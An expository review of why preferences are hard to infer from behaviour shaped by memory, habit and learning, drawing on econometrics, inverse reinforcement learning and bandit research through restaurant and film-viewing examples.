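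Students' accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of under an hour to 59% after gaps of over thirty days, so they did forget. But only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap of a day or more. Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered the true parameters exactly in noiseless simulations with planned periods of practice and rest. Recovery was much weaker when they simulated right and wrong answers, even with a planned schedule. A record of fifty Friday visits to the same restaurant is more like the unplanned records than the planned ones.

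### Taste or inertia

Economists faced a related problem when they studied why people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may damage people's prospects, or some people may have had worse prospects all along. James Heckman analysed the difference between these explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). The first is an example of state dependence, which means that a past choice or experience causes a later one. Lasting differences between people can look like state dependence even when the past has no effect.

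In the restaurant case, let $y_{it}$ be 1 if person $i$ books Italian on Friday $t$ and 0 if she books Thai. A simple form of the model is

$$y_{it} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad a_i + \gamma\, y_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{it} > 0$$

where $a_i$ is her lasting taste, $\gamma$ is the effect of having booked Italian last time, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ stands for everything else that differs from week to week. With the usual assumption about $\varepsilon_{it}$, this is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$.

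Diners in two imaginary towns choose between Italian and Thai food. In the first town, half prefer Italian by 2 points, half prefer Thai by 2 points, and their last booking doesn't affect their choice. In the second, everyone has the same tastes, but each diner leans towards wherever she went last. If that lean is about 1.3 points, diners in both towns repeat their previous booking 79% of the time.

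Diners in the two towns behave differently after breaking a pattern. After two Italian bookings and then a Thai one, a diner in the town of fixed tastes goes back to Italian 79% of the time, because the Thai booking was probably a fluke. In the town of habits, a diner with the same history goes back to Italian only 21% of the time.

But this test works only because the habit there depends on the latest booking alone. Suppose instead that each diner starts with one Italian ticket and one Thai ticket in a bag. Every Friday she draws a ticket at random, books that restaurant, and puts the ticket back with another of the same kind. Everyone starts out identical, so all the differences between diners come from their pasts. The chance that a diner books Italian, Italian and then Thai is

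$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

Now suppose that each diner has a fixed chance $p$ of booking Italian, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same sequence has probability

$$\int_0^1 p^2 (1-p)\, dp = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

The two answers match for every sequence of any length, so no amount of watching diners would tell an observer whether the past had shaped their choices or only revealed their tastes.

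Real records also tend to begin after the diner has already made some bookings, which Heckman called the problem of initial conditions. The first recorded booking already reflects her taste and all her earlier bookings. People who like Italian food will tend to start with Italian and continue with it, so an observer who treats the first booking as an arbitrary starting point will mistake some of their taste for inertia.

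The observer can also wrongly conclude that the woman doesn't like Thai food. In the earlier example, she switched to Italian after a bad evening, but her previous Thai bookings left the observer 99.98% sure that she liked Thai food. If the record had started a week after the bad evening and nobody had mentioned that evening, the observer would have put the probability that she liked Thai food at 0.005%.

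Price changes can help, because they sometimes push people into a choice for reasons unrelated to their tastes. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied American households' purchases of margarine and chilled orange juice. Households tended to buy the brand they had bought last time. This pattern persisted when the model let tastes vary very flexibly between households, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each household's purchases, as it should if the order mattered. They also found that slowly changing tastes didn't explain the pattern.

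They then compared three explanations for the inertia. If people stuck to a brand because looking for others took effort, a prominent display should have weakened the inertia. If people were still learning about the brands, the inertia should have faded with experience. The data fitted neither prediction but were consistent with loyalty, meaning that buying a brand made people more inclined to buy it again. Margarine is cheap and people buy it often, so memories of single purchases may matter less than they do for restaurants.

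### Habits and what they do to preferences

A habit usually builds up over more than one week. A simple model of habit formation keeps a running stock $h_t$ of past Italian bookings and adds it to the woman's leaning towards Italian:

$$V_t = \theta_I + \kappa h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,h_t + \delta\, y_t$$

Here $\theta_I$ is how much she likes Italian food compared with Thai before any habit forms, $\kappa$ is the strength of the habit, and $\delta$ is how fast the habit grows and fades. When $\delta = 1$, only the last booking counts, and the model reduces to Heckman's equation.

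Suppose she mildly prefers Thai food ($\theta_I = -1$), with $\kappa = 3$ and $\delta = 0.2$. On the first Friday she books Italian 27% of the time. If a colleague then organises ten Fridays in a row at the Italian restaurant, the stock rises to 0.89, and she'll book it 84% of the time when she next chooses for herself. An observer who starts watching then will see an apparent preference for Italian food of 1.7 points.

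Even an observer who knew every number in this model could not tell from it whether the habit term $\kappa h_t$ reflects greater enjoyment or automatic choice. In most economic models, habit changes what people enjoy, so after ten weeks she gets more out of the pasta. The same equation also describes someone who books the Italian place automatically and enjoys it no more than before. An assistant should respect an acquired taste, but it might help her by interrupting an automatic booking.

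Collins argues that automatic repetition explains a good deal of behaviour that psychologists usually credit to learned values. The habit in her best model follows the rule

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H)$$

This is the delta rule with the reward replaced by 1, so $H$ records the person's past choices but not their outcomes.

Her main evidence is people's mistakes in the picture task. Someone who was learning values should have avoided whichever of the two wrong responses had failed more often. But in four of the five datasets with blocks of six pictures, participants' errors in those blocks no longer depended on past failures. In two datasets, late in learning and with many pictures, people tended to repeat the wrong response they had made most often.

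Collins compared many models that combined short-term memory with the delta rule. All of them predicted that people would avoid past errors more than they did, even when the delta rule did not update after failures. The combination of short-term memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets, on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. It also fitted best in a seventh, where the correct response earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time.

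She then simulated choices between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. When short-term memory guided about half of the decision, the habit came to favour the better option much as a learned value would. Someone who saw only those choices could easily fit the delta rule and report how much the person valued each option. If the woman chooses her Friday restaurant this way, a high fitted value for the Italian restaurant might show only that she has been there often.

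Collins doesn't rule out value learning. A model combining short-term memory, habit and the delta rule fitted these datasets less well but could reproduce the pattern of errors, and other tasks might draw more on learned values. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives some independent support from a four-option game like the one Eckstein and colleagues used. The program that best predicted people's choices seemed at first to update the chosen option's value gradually, but the researchers could replace this with a simpler rule in which the latest reward overwrites the old value.

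### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In all these cases, the observer knew roughly how the person's mind worked and had to estimate some numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without that knowledge. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including her memory, biases and mistakes. Her policy $\pi$ describes what she would do in every situation, and a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

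Even an observer who knows a woman's whole policy, including what she would do at a new Thai restaurant or after the memory had faded, can't infer her preferences. The observer has the result of every test that could have distinguished the two women, but for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

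That planner looks like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and follows $\pi$ as a fixed rule.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
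- She wants to do anything except what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd explanation is about as simple as any compatible explanation could be. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces $\pi$, and this takes only a little extra code. A little more code turns $\pi$ into any of the three absurd pairs. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

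$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is complexity and $c$ is a constant that covers the extra code.

A similar argument shows that simplicity can't determine whether she likes or dislikes something. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Every sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour therefore has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which she hates everything she seems to want but reliably pursues it anyway.

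The size of $c$ depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour either the sensible account or its twin, and the proof gives no reason to expect it to favour the sensible one.

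They also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of that difference. This conjecture is plausible but unproved.

The practical danger is large if the observer has no other information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. However, the theorem applies only to an observer who sees nothing but behaviour. Two people could act alike in every situation while their mental processes differed, and the theorem does not cover evidence about those processes.

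### Assumptions that help

One response is to assume more about the planner. The joint model requires $\beta$ to be positive, which excludes the twin who pursues what she hates. Russell's assumption of minimal rationality has much the same effect. Minardi and Savochkin's uniqueness theorem for memorable consumption also depends on strong assumptions about how people choose. But such assumptions can be false, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of the reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Requiring a positive $\beta$ also doesn't distinguish between the two women, because both choose sensibly given what they remember.

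Another reply starts from the fact that people interpret each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One example, from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry and isn't enjoying it. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of these assumptions would be far too long to write by hand.

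An observer could try to learn these assumptions from people instead. It might learn that most people would attribute the woman's sudden switch after a bad evening to that evening, not to a new love of pasta. But the observer would also have to infer how people interpret each other from their behaviour, so it needs some assumptions before it can begin. People's interpretations also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values.

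de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests using the connections between a person's values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never seen the cousin near one, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value. On his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

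where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake, and each impact is the difference $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. If having flu is worth −100 to someone and she believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccine is worth 6 to her.

These connections could help an observer tell the two women apart. If the observer already knows that one of them loves lemongrass, chilli and lime, it would be surprising if she disliked Thai food, and a bad memory becomes a better explanation. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example about Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. If Ben is known to hate anchovies, he probably thought the can was tuna.

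However, the observer has to get some of a person's values right before it can infer others from them. The structure of her values also can't rule out the reversed twin, whose values all have the opposite sign. If we change the sign of everything she values for its own sake, the formula changes the sign of every other value too, and all the connections still hold. So the observer can use the structure to detect a single mistake about what she likes, but not to detect that it has every value reversed.

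### Settling for a range

An observer could also keep every reward function that fits the behaviour instead of looking for just one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. They assume a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep the reward functions under which everyone stays within their own limit.

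Suppose the woman books Italian 88% of the time, and the observer assumes that she loses at most 1 point per Friday on average by booking the worse restaurant. If Thai dinners are better for her by $d$ points, she loses $0.88d$ per Friday, so $d$ can be at most 1.1. If Italian dinners are better by $d$ points, she loses only $0.12d$, so $d$ can be as high as 8. Now suppose her sister has the same tastes, books each restaurant half the time and also loses at most 1 point. Then neither restaurant can be better by more than 2 points. From both women's bookings, the observer can conclude that the true difference lies somewhere between Thai being better by 1.1 points and Italian being better by 2.

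The observer still doesn't know which food she prefers, but Italian is the safer booking because it risks a loss of 1.1 points, while Thai risks a loss of 2.

Kim and colleagues prove that the range of reward functions never widens as they add people. They also give conditions under which it narrows towards the reward functions that fit ideal behaviour. This can happen even if nobody in the group behaves nearly ideally, as long as their mistakes differ enough. Standard methods that pick a single reward function can remain wrong by a fixed amount in cases where this method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer.

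These inferences depend on the assumed limits being true. If the woman really prefers Thai food by 2 points and avoids it because of the bad evening, she loses almost 1.8 points every Friday. The assumed limit of 1 point would then rule out her real preference, and the observer would have no sign of the mistake. A reward function that values everything equally also fits every limit, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose a useful function from those that fit.

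How much behaviour can reveal about a person's reward function also depends on how they weigh the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who, like Alice passing the doughnut shop, don't discount rewards by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. For any such person, in some settings two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, but an assistant that discounts consistently would need a different plan for each. So even an observer who models Alice's temptation correctly may not learn enough to plan on her behalf.

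Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs has a similar effect. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what an AI system is trying to achieve and that the system pursues it as well as its beliefs allow. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients. The observer wants to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

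Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite choices. The system might believe that the second treatment is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better, on a scale where the difference in expected benefit can range from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can more easily rule out a choice if the new circumstances were common in the old records.

The woman's beliefs about restaurants come largely from memory. An observer that knew exactly how much she would enjoy every dinner might still be unable to predict her bookings in a new city, where the menus could remind her of evenings that nothing in her old neighbourhood brought to mind.

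## Observing a person who is still learning what they like

The woman's memory of one bad evening kept her from learning more about Thai food. By contrast, a film viewer who has just joined a streaming service is still learning how much she likes thrillers, comedies or westerns. Her memory state is a running estimate for each genre, and each film she watches makes those estimates a little more accurate. The service records what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

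An observer can learn about her tastes from her first few months, even though she is mostly guessing then, because the way she changes her mind also depends on her tastes. Ignoring those months and using only what she watches later would be safe if she ends up knowing what she likes, but it would discard useful evidence.

### Helping someone who doesn't know yet

Researchers usually study this kind of learning with a multi-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Her regret is the total reward she misses by not choosing the best option every time. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, added a robot that tries to help. In each round, the person asks for an option and the robot decides which one she gets. She then sees the reward, but the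 robot sees only her requests.

If the viewer already knows what she likes, and asks for her favourite more often than anything else, the robot can easily help her by giving her whatever she has asked for most. On average, the total enjoyment she loses to its mistakes stays limited, however long the game lasts. If she is still learning, the same policy can fail permanently. Suppose she always asks for the genre she has enjoyed most so far, and her first thriller is a bad one. She asks for comedies from then on, the robot keeps giving her comedies, and neither finds out that she would have loved most thrillers. The robot can avoid this by occasionally giving her each genre, less and less often over time.

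Chan and colleagues also simulated an observer that saw five choices and had to estimate how often each of four options paid out. They scored it by the probability it gave to the true answer, on a scale where zero is the score for seeing no choices. For a learner who usually picks the option with the best record, an observer that modelled the learning scored 0.49. A second observer, which assumed the person knew her preferences but sometimes made mistakes, scored −0.23, so it would have done better to ignore her choices. The second observer scored below zero for three of the five kinds of learner.

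People who learn well are not always informative to observe. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after a win and switch after a loss. Someone who does this will always choose worse options a fixed share of the time, but the robot can infer from each request whether her last option won. Over 50 rounds, her regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

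The robot has to know which kind of learner it is helping. The learner who usually picks the option that has given the best results so far gained 2.1 points from a robot trained to help her, but lost reward with every robot trained for another kind of person.

### What a change of mind reveals

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In their simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. The observer sees which fruit the person gets, but not how much she likes it.

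Suppose the actions are two buttons, and each gives either fruit half the time. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer a button, so an observer can't learn her taste in fruit from her presses. Someone who is still learning doesn't know that the buttons are random. If she presses the left one, gets an apple and presses it again, she probably likes apples. Say a fruit she likes is worth 1, one she dislikes is worth −1, and her first fruit moves her estimate of that button from 0 to the fruit's value. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she presses the same button again 73% of the time if she liked the fruit and 27% of the time if she didn't. If the observer starts at even odds, one repeat press after an apple raises the probability that she likes apples from 50% to 73%.

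Giles and Chan then built a larger environment in which an expert behaves the same way under four different reward functions. The observer learned nothing about which one was right from watching the expert 500 times, but became almost certain after watching a learner 500 times, at least when $\beta$ was 5.

The learner isn't always more informative than the expert. In another test, a simulated walker crossed a five-by-five grid with a hole and two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4 points. The learner was more informative when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but the expert was more informative when choices were precise ($\beta = 10$). The expert's choices clearly show which route she thinks is best, while the learner's give weaker evidence about many routes, since each change in her behaviour reflects what she thought of the last one.

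An observer that treated the learner as an expert wasted nearly all of this information. It began with a 4% probability on the correct pair of prizes, since there were 25 possible pairs, and after 181 walks that probability was barely higher. The earliest walks misled it most. This supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them, though an observer that modelled the learning could use the early walks too.

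Wrong assumptions about the details of the learning did less harm. The simulated walkers differed in how much they judged a step by everything that followed it and how much by their current estimate of the next square. For a walker halfway between the two, the observer gave the right prizes a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed. This result looks more encouraging than the robots' failure with unfamiliar learners, but those learners' strategies differed more than the walkers' did. Both studies used simulated people, so neither shows which case is closer to real viewers.

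Someone new to a task may also know what she wants but be bad at getting it. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) inferred people's preferences together with their expertise, which they represented by the amount of noise in the choice rule. When the scale of the rewards is free, an observer can explain steadier choices by stronger preferences rather than greater expertise. The version that compared a fixed list of hypotheses prevented this by making the weights on a person's preferences add up to 1. In simulations, assuming the wrong level of expertise led to about 100 times as much regret as inferring both together.

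Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tried the method on six real people, who had each written rules for a robot in a simulated warehouse and then steered it through once. One person's drive had two good explanations. Either she was skilled and didn't care about using the preferred roads, or she was clumsy and didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas. More drives might have shown which was right, but they assumed that expertise stays fixed, and a person who drives the same route twenty times will probably get better at it.

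### How long she takes to give up

When Russell first raised the inverse problem in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed that an observer can do this for some learners, and can also work out how much worse the rejected options are. For example, an observer who sees someone watch only thrillers can tell that she likes them best. If the observer also saw her try westerns first, the point at which she gave up on them shows roughly how much less she liked them.

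One of their learners tries every option in turn and drops an option once its average falls far enough below the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall at which she drops it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times she has tried each option and $T$ is the total number of choices she'll make. The shortfall she tolerates gets smaller as she gathers evidence. If the viewer plans to watch 1,000 films and drops westerns after 86 of them, they must be about 0.8 worse than her favourite genre. If she drops them after 221, they are about 0.5 worse. Nobody is this patient with westerns, but people do tend to abandon terrible options quickly and take longer over close calls.

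An observer that doesn't know how cautious the viewer is can still work out the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that westerns fall short of thrillers by twice as much as comedies do. But Guo and colleagues proved that, for any learner and any method, the error in estimating an option can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many tries. A viewer who learns efficiently soon stops watching genres she dislikes, so the observer learns least about those.

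What she explores also has to depend on what she enjoys. Suppose she picks her first 30 films by lottery and then watches only the genre she liked best. She has explored plenty, but she would have watched the same 30 films whatever she thought of them, so her choices reveal only her favourite genre.

### What an observer can guarantee

All these observers knew or assumed how the person learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer could guarantee while assuming much less. Their observer sees the person's choices but not her rewards, and at each step it estimates her true reward function $R^*$ as $R_t$. They considered two kinds of learner.

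A no-regret learner may learn in any way she likes, as long as her regret grows more slowly than the number of choices:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{\text{best}} - R^*(a_t)\big) \;\le\; f(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of her best option, $a_t$ is her choice at step $t$, and $f(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, for example, she loses at most 0.1 points per film on average over 100 films and at most 0.01 over 10,000.

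A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed $\beta$, from her current estimates $\hat R_t$. Her estimates must approach the truth quickly enough that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat R_t - R^*\|_\infty \;\le\; f(T)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest error across all the options, and $f(T)$ again grows more slowly than $T$.

They measured the observer's error in three ways, each added up over time. The least demanding measure is the reward someone would lose by following the observer's advice about the best option. The next compares the choice probabilities implied by the observer's estimate with the true ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The most demanding is the largest error in the observer's estimate of any option's reward. "Possible" in the table means that some method makes the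 average error shrink towards zero.

| What the observer has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Open |
| The choice probabilities | Impossible | Open |
| The reward of every option | Impossible | Possible |

The entries are the same when each choice also changes the situation the person faces next.

A viewer who watches only thrillers is enough to prove the impossibility. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and comedies and westerns 0, or all three may be worth ⅓. She has no regret in either case, because nothing else would have been better. The observer's safest guess is halfway between the two, with ⅔ for thrillers and ⅙ for each of the others, which is wrong about thrillers by ⅓ in both cases. The error is still ⅓ after 1,000 films, because she never watches anything else.

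This is consistent with the result about giving up on westerns. That learner also has low regret, but her observer knows her rule for dropping a genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the observer knows only that a person's regret grows slowly, and some people whose regret grows slowly reveal nothing beyond their favourite.

Finding the favourite is easy by comparison. At each step, the observer gives a reward of 1 to whatever she chose last and 0 to everything else, so it always recommends her previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its first guess can lose at most 1 point, and its total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. Suppose thrillers are worth 0.8, comedies 0.5 and westerns 0.2, and she watches a comedy, a thriller, a western and then two more thrillers. She loses 0.9 points. An observer that starts by guessing westerns and then copies her loses 1.5, which is within the limit of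 1.9.

### Averaging a Boltzmann learner's choices

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never stops choosing the things she likes less. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and finds the rewards that would make the Boltzmann rule produce those shares. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of her past choices that went to option $a$, and $\ell_t$ is the average of $\log p_t$ across all the options, the estimate is

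$$R_t(a) = \frac{\log p_t(a) - \ell_t}{\beta}$$

Her choices depend only on differences between rewards, so this formula fixes the total at zero.

Suppose the viewer has $\beta = 1$ and real preferences that would lead her to choose thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. She watches four films of each genre while learning her taste, and from then on she knows it. On average, she will have watched 32 thrillers, 12 comedies and 8 westerns after 52 films, and 284, 84 and 44 after 412.

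| Films watched | Thrillers | Comedies | Westerns | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 52 | 0.79 | −0.19 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| 412 | 1.03 | −0.19 | −0.84 | 0.04 |
| True values | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 | |

The first 12 films make her look indifferent, and they keep the estimates closer together for a long time afterwards. The method treats her early guesses and her later, informed choices as equally good evidence. It also can't use the order of her choices, so it learns nothing from her changes of mind.

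Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, with probability $1-\epsilon$, the largest error at step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2|\mathcal{A}|(T-1)/\epsilon\big)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options. The first term accounts for chance in her choices, and the second for her own mistakes about what she likes. The number $\kappa_t$ is the smallest share or true choice probability of any option, about 0.1 here because of the westerns. If she also chose another genre 1% of the time, the bound would be ten times as large. If she has never watched a western, the formula includes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so the guarantee applies only once she has tried every genre.

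The bound is very cautious. For this viewer, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first term falls below half a point only after about 50,000 films, although the error due to chance would typically be only about 0.1 after 412 films. So the result shows that the method works in the long run, but it's a poor guide to how much data a streaming service would need.

The viewer provides information by continuing to choose comedies and westerns after she knows she prefers thrillers. She loses about 0.45 points per film indefinitely by doing this, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer has to decide whether the person it is watching is closer to this viewer or to a no-regret learner.

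The open entries in the table are less worrying than they look, because a guarantee about every reward also gives one about the best option. If the observer's estimate of every reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option with the highest estimate can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. This guarantee has the same weakness when she rarely chooses something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that there is a better guarantee that doesn't depend on her rarest choice.

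### Whether her estimates reach the truth

Both kinds of learner eventually choose correctly, in one sense or the other. This is plausible for someone who watches three films a week and remembers fairly well which ones she enjoyed. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann learner would need perfect estimates of her rewards, and that people's limited abilities may prevent this.

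Selective memory can prevent it permanently. The woman who recalls good Thai dinners a fifth as easily as bad ones keeps expecting 5.3 from a restaurant whose dinners average 7.1. Her error of 1.8 never shrinks, so $f$ grows in proportion to the number of Fridays and the second term of the bound stays large. If the Italian restaurant is always worth 6 and $\beta = 1$, she books it 67% of the time. An observer using the averaging method will conclude, with more confidence every month, that she prefers Italian by 0.7 points, although she would enjoy Thai more by 1.1. She isn't a no-regret learner, since she loses more than 0.7 points per Friday on average. An observer that copies her last booking will lose the same amount.

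Fading memory causes a milder problem. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate keeps shifting with how good the last few dinners happened to be. If dinners vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, her estimate will keep varying with a standard deviation of about 1.2, however many dinners she eats. These errors go in both directions, so they mostly make her look less decisive than she is. The learners that Giles and Chan simulated avoid the problem because their learning rate falls with every visit, which gives old and new experiences about equal weight.

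The first term of the bound concerns the gap between the observer's estimate and the learner's, which closes as the observer sees more choices, whether or not the learner is right. The second term concerns the gap between the learner's estimate and the truth, and the observer can't tell how large that gap is from her choices alone. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore set out to infer only the learner's estimates. They argue that, without further information, her actions can reveal nothing else about reward.

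Even this works only while she is still exploring. For a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ and two options, a change from 50% to 51% in how often she picks one means that her estimates have moved apart by 0.04 points. A change from 98% to 99% means 0.7 points, so once she nearly always picks the same option, a small error in measuring how often she picks it leads to a large error in inferring her estimates. Petriconi and colleagues found the same problem in the learners they studied, who choose an option more often the more likely it seems to be the best. In one set of simulations, they measured the choice probabilities by holding each learner's estimates fixed for at least 500 choices at a time. Few real viewers would watch 500 films without changing their minds about anything.

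An assistant could also try to correct the woman's estimates. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that infers a user's cognitive state and limits, then decides whether to do nothing, suggest an action or remind the user of something they have seen. The reminders come from a list of important observations, defined partly using the designers' knowledge of the task. For the woman, the list would have to include the six good Thai dinners, but an observer that has seen only her bookings doesn't know they were good.

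## Evidence that separates memories from preferences

An observer that has seen only the woman's bookings can't tell whether she prefers Thai food by 2 points but remembers a bad evening (30% likely in the earlier example), or prefers Italian by 2 points and has no such memory (70%). In both cases she books Italian 88% of the time. Further evidence helps only if it would differ between the two cases, and much evidence that seems relevant would be the same in both.

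### Moves and shocks

Someone who moves to another part of the country takes her memories with her but leaves behind the local shops, prices and advertisements. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) used this in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* to study why a brand of packaged goods can dominate one part of the United States and sell poorly in another. They combined people's purchase records with details of where they had lived. A migrant chooses from the same products as her new neighbours, so if she keeps buying different brands, the difference probably comes from her past.

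When people moved, about 60% of the gap between the buying habits of their old and new regions closed at once. The rest took more than 20 years to halve. If 60% of shoppers in the old region choose a certain coffee and 20% do in the new one, new arrivals would choose it about 36% of the time, and still at least 28% of the time two decades later. Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that these lasting brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

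Moves between regions help to separate the effects of a person's past from those of her present surroundings, but they don't show how the past affects her choices. A migrant who still buys the coffee she grew up with may have acquired a taste for it or buy it out of habit. She may also remember it as good and never have tried the local brand. Some people may also move to a region because they already like what it offers, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

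A move would reveal more about the woman than about the coffee drinker, because she would leave the old Thai restaurant behind, while the coffee is sold in both regions. Her response to a Thai restaurant in her new city would separate her memories from her preferences, as with the newly opened one in the earlier example, unless its menu also reminded her of the cold curry.

*Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had experienced low stock market returns over their lives were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. If they did own shares, they put less of their money into them.

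These people may have expected low returns, or they may have disliked risk more than others did. In a standard model of investing, the share of wealth that a person puts into the stock market is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is how much more she expects to earn on shares than on savings, $\sigma$ is how much returns vary, and $\gamma$ is how much she dislikes risk. With $\sigma$ at 20%, someone who expects an extra 3% a year and has $\gamma = 3$ invests a quarter of her wealth. So does someone who expects an extra 6% and has $\gamma = 6$. Their investments are identical, but they hold back for different reasons. If the first expects low returns only because she remembers a crash as worse than it was, correcting her memory would lead her to invest more.

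Here the observer can distinguish memories from preferences by asking each person what returns she expects. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so beliefs are probably part of the explanation. But their preferences could also have changed. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reported that Malmendier and Nagel's next goal was to work out how much each contributed.

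A later review, *Experience Effects in Finance*, reports that the effects of experience are specific to the domain where the experience occurred. This also suggests that beliefs are involved, since a person who had come to dislike risk in general should avoid it elsewhere too. It adds that information from outside people's own experience does little to change these effects. An observer therefore can't test for a misleading memory just by telling someone the facts and seeing whether she changes her mind. If the woman hears about the new chef and still books Italian, she may dislike Thai food, or her memory of the cold curry may outweigh the news.

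Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024), in *What makes depression babies different*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in an experiment. Some participants invested through a simulated crash, while others learned about the crash from graphs. The researchers then measured how much risk participants took, how much they disliked risk, and what they expected the market to do, paying them for accurate predictions. Those who experienced the crash took less risk, but neither their expectations nor their risk preferences had discernibly changed. Across participants, risk-taking was related to measured risk preferences but not to expectations.

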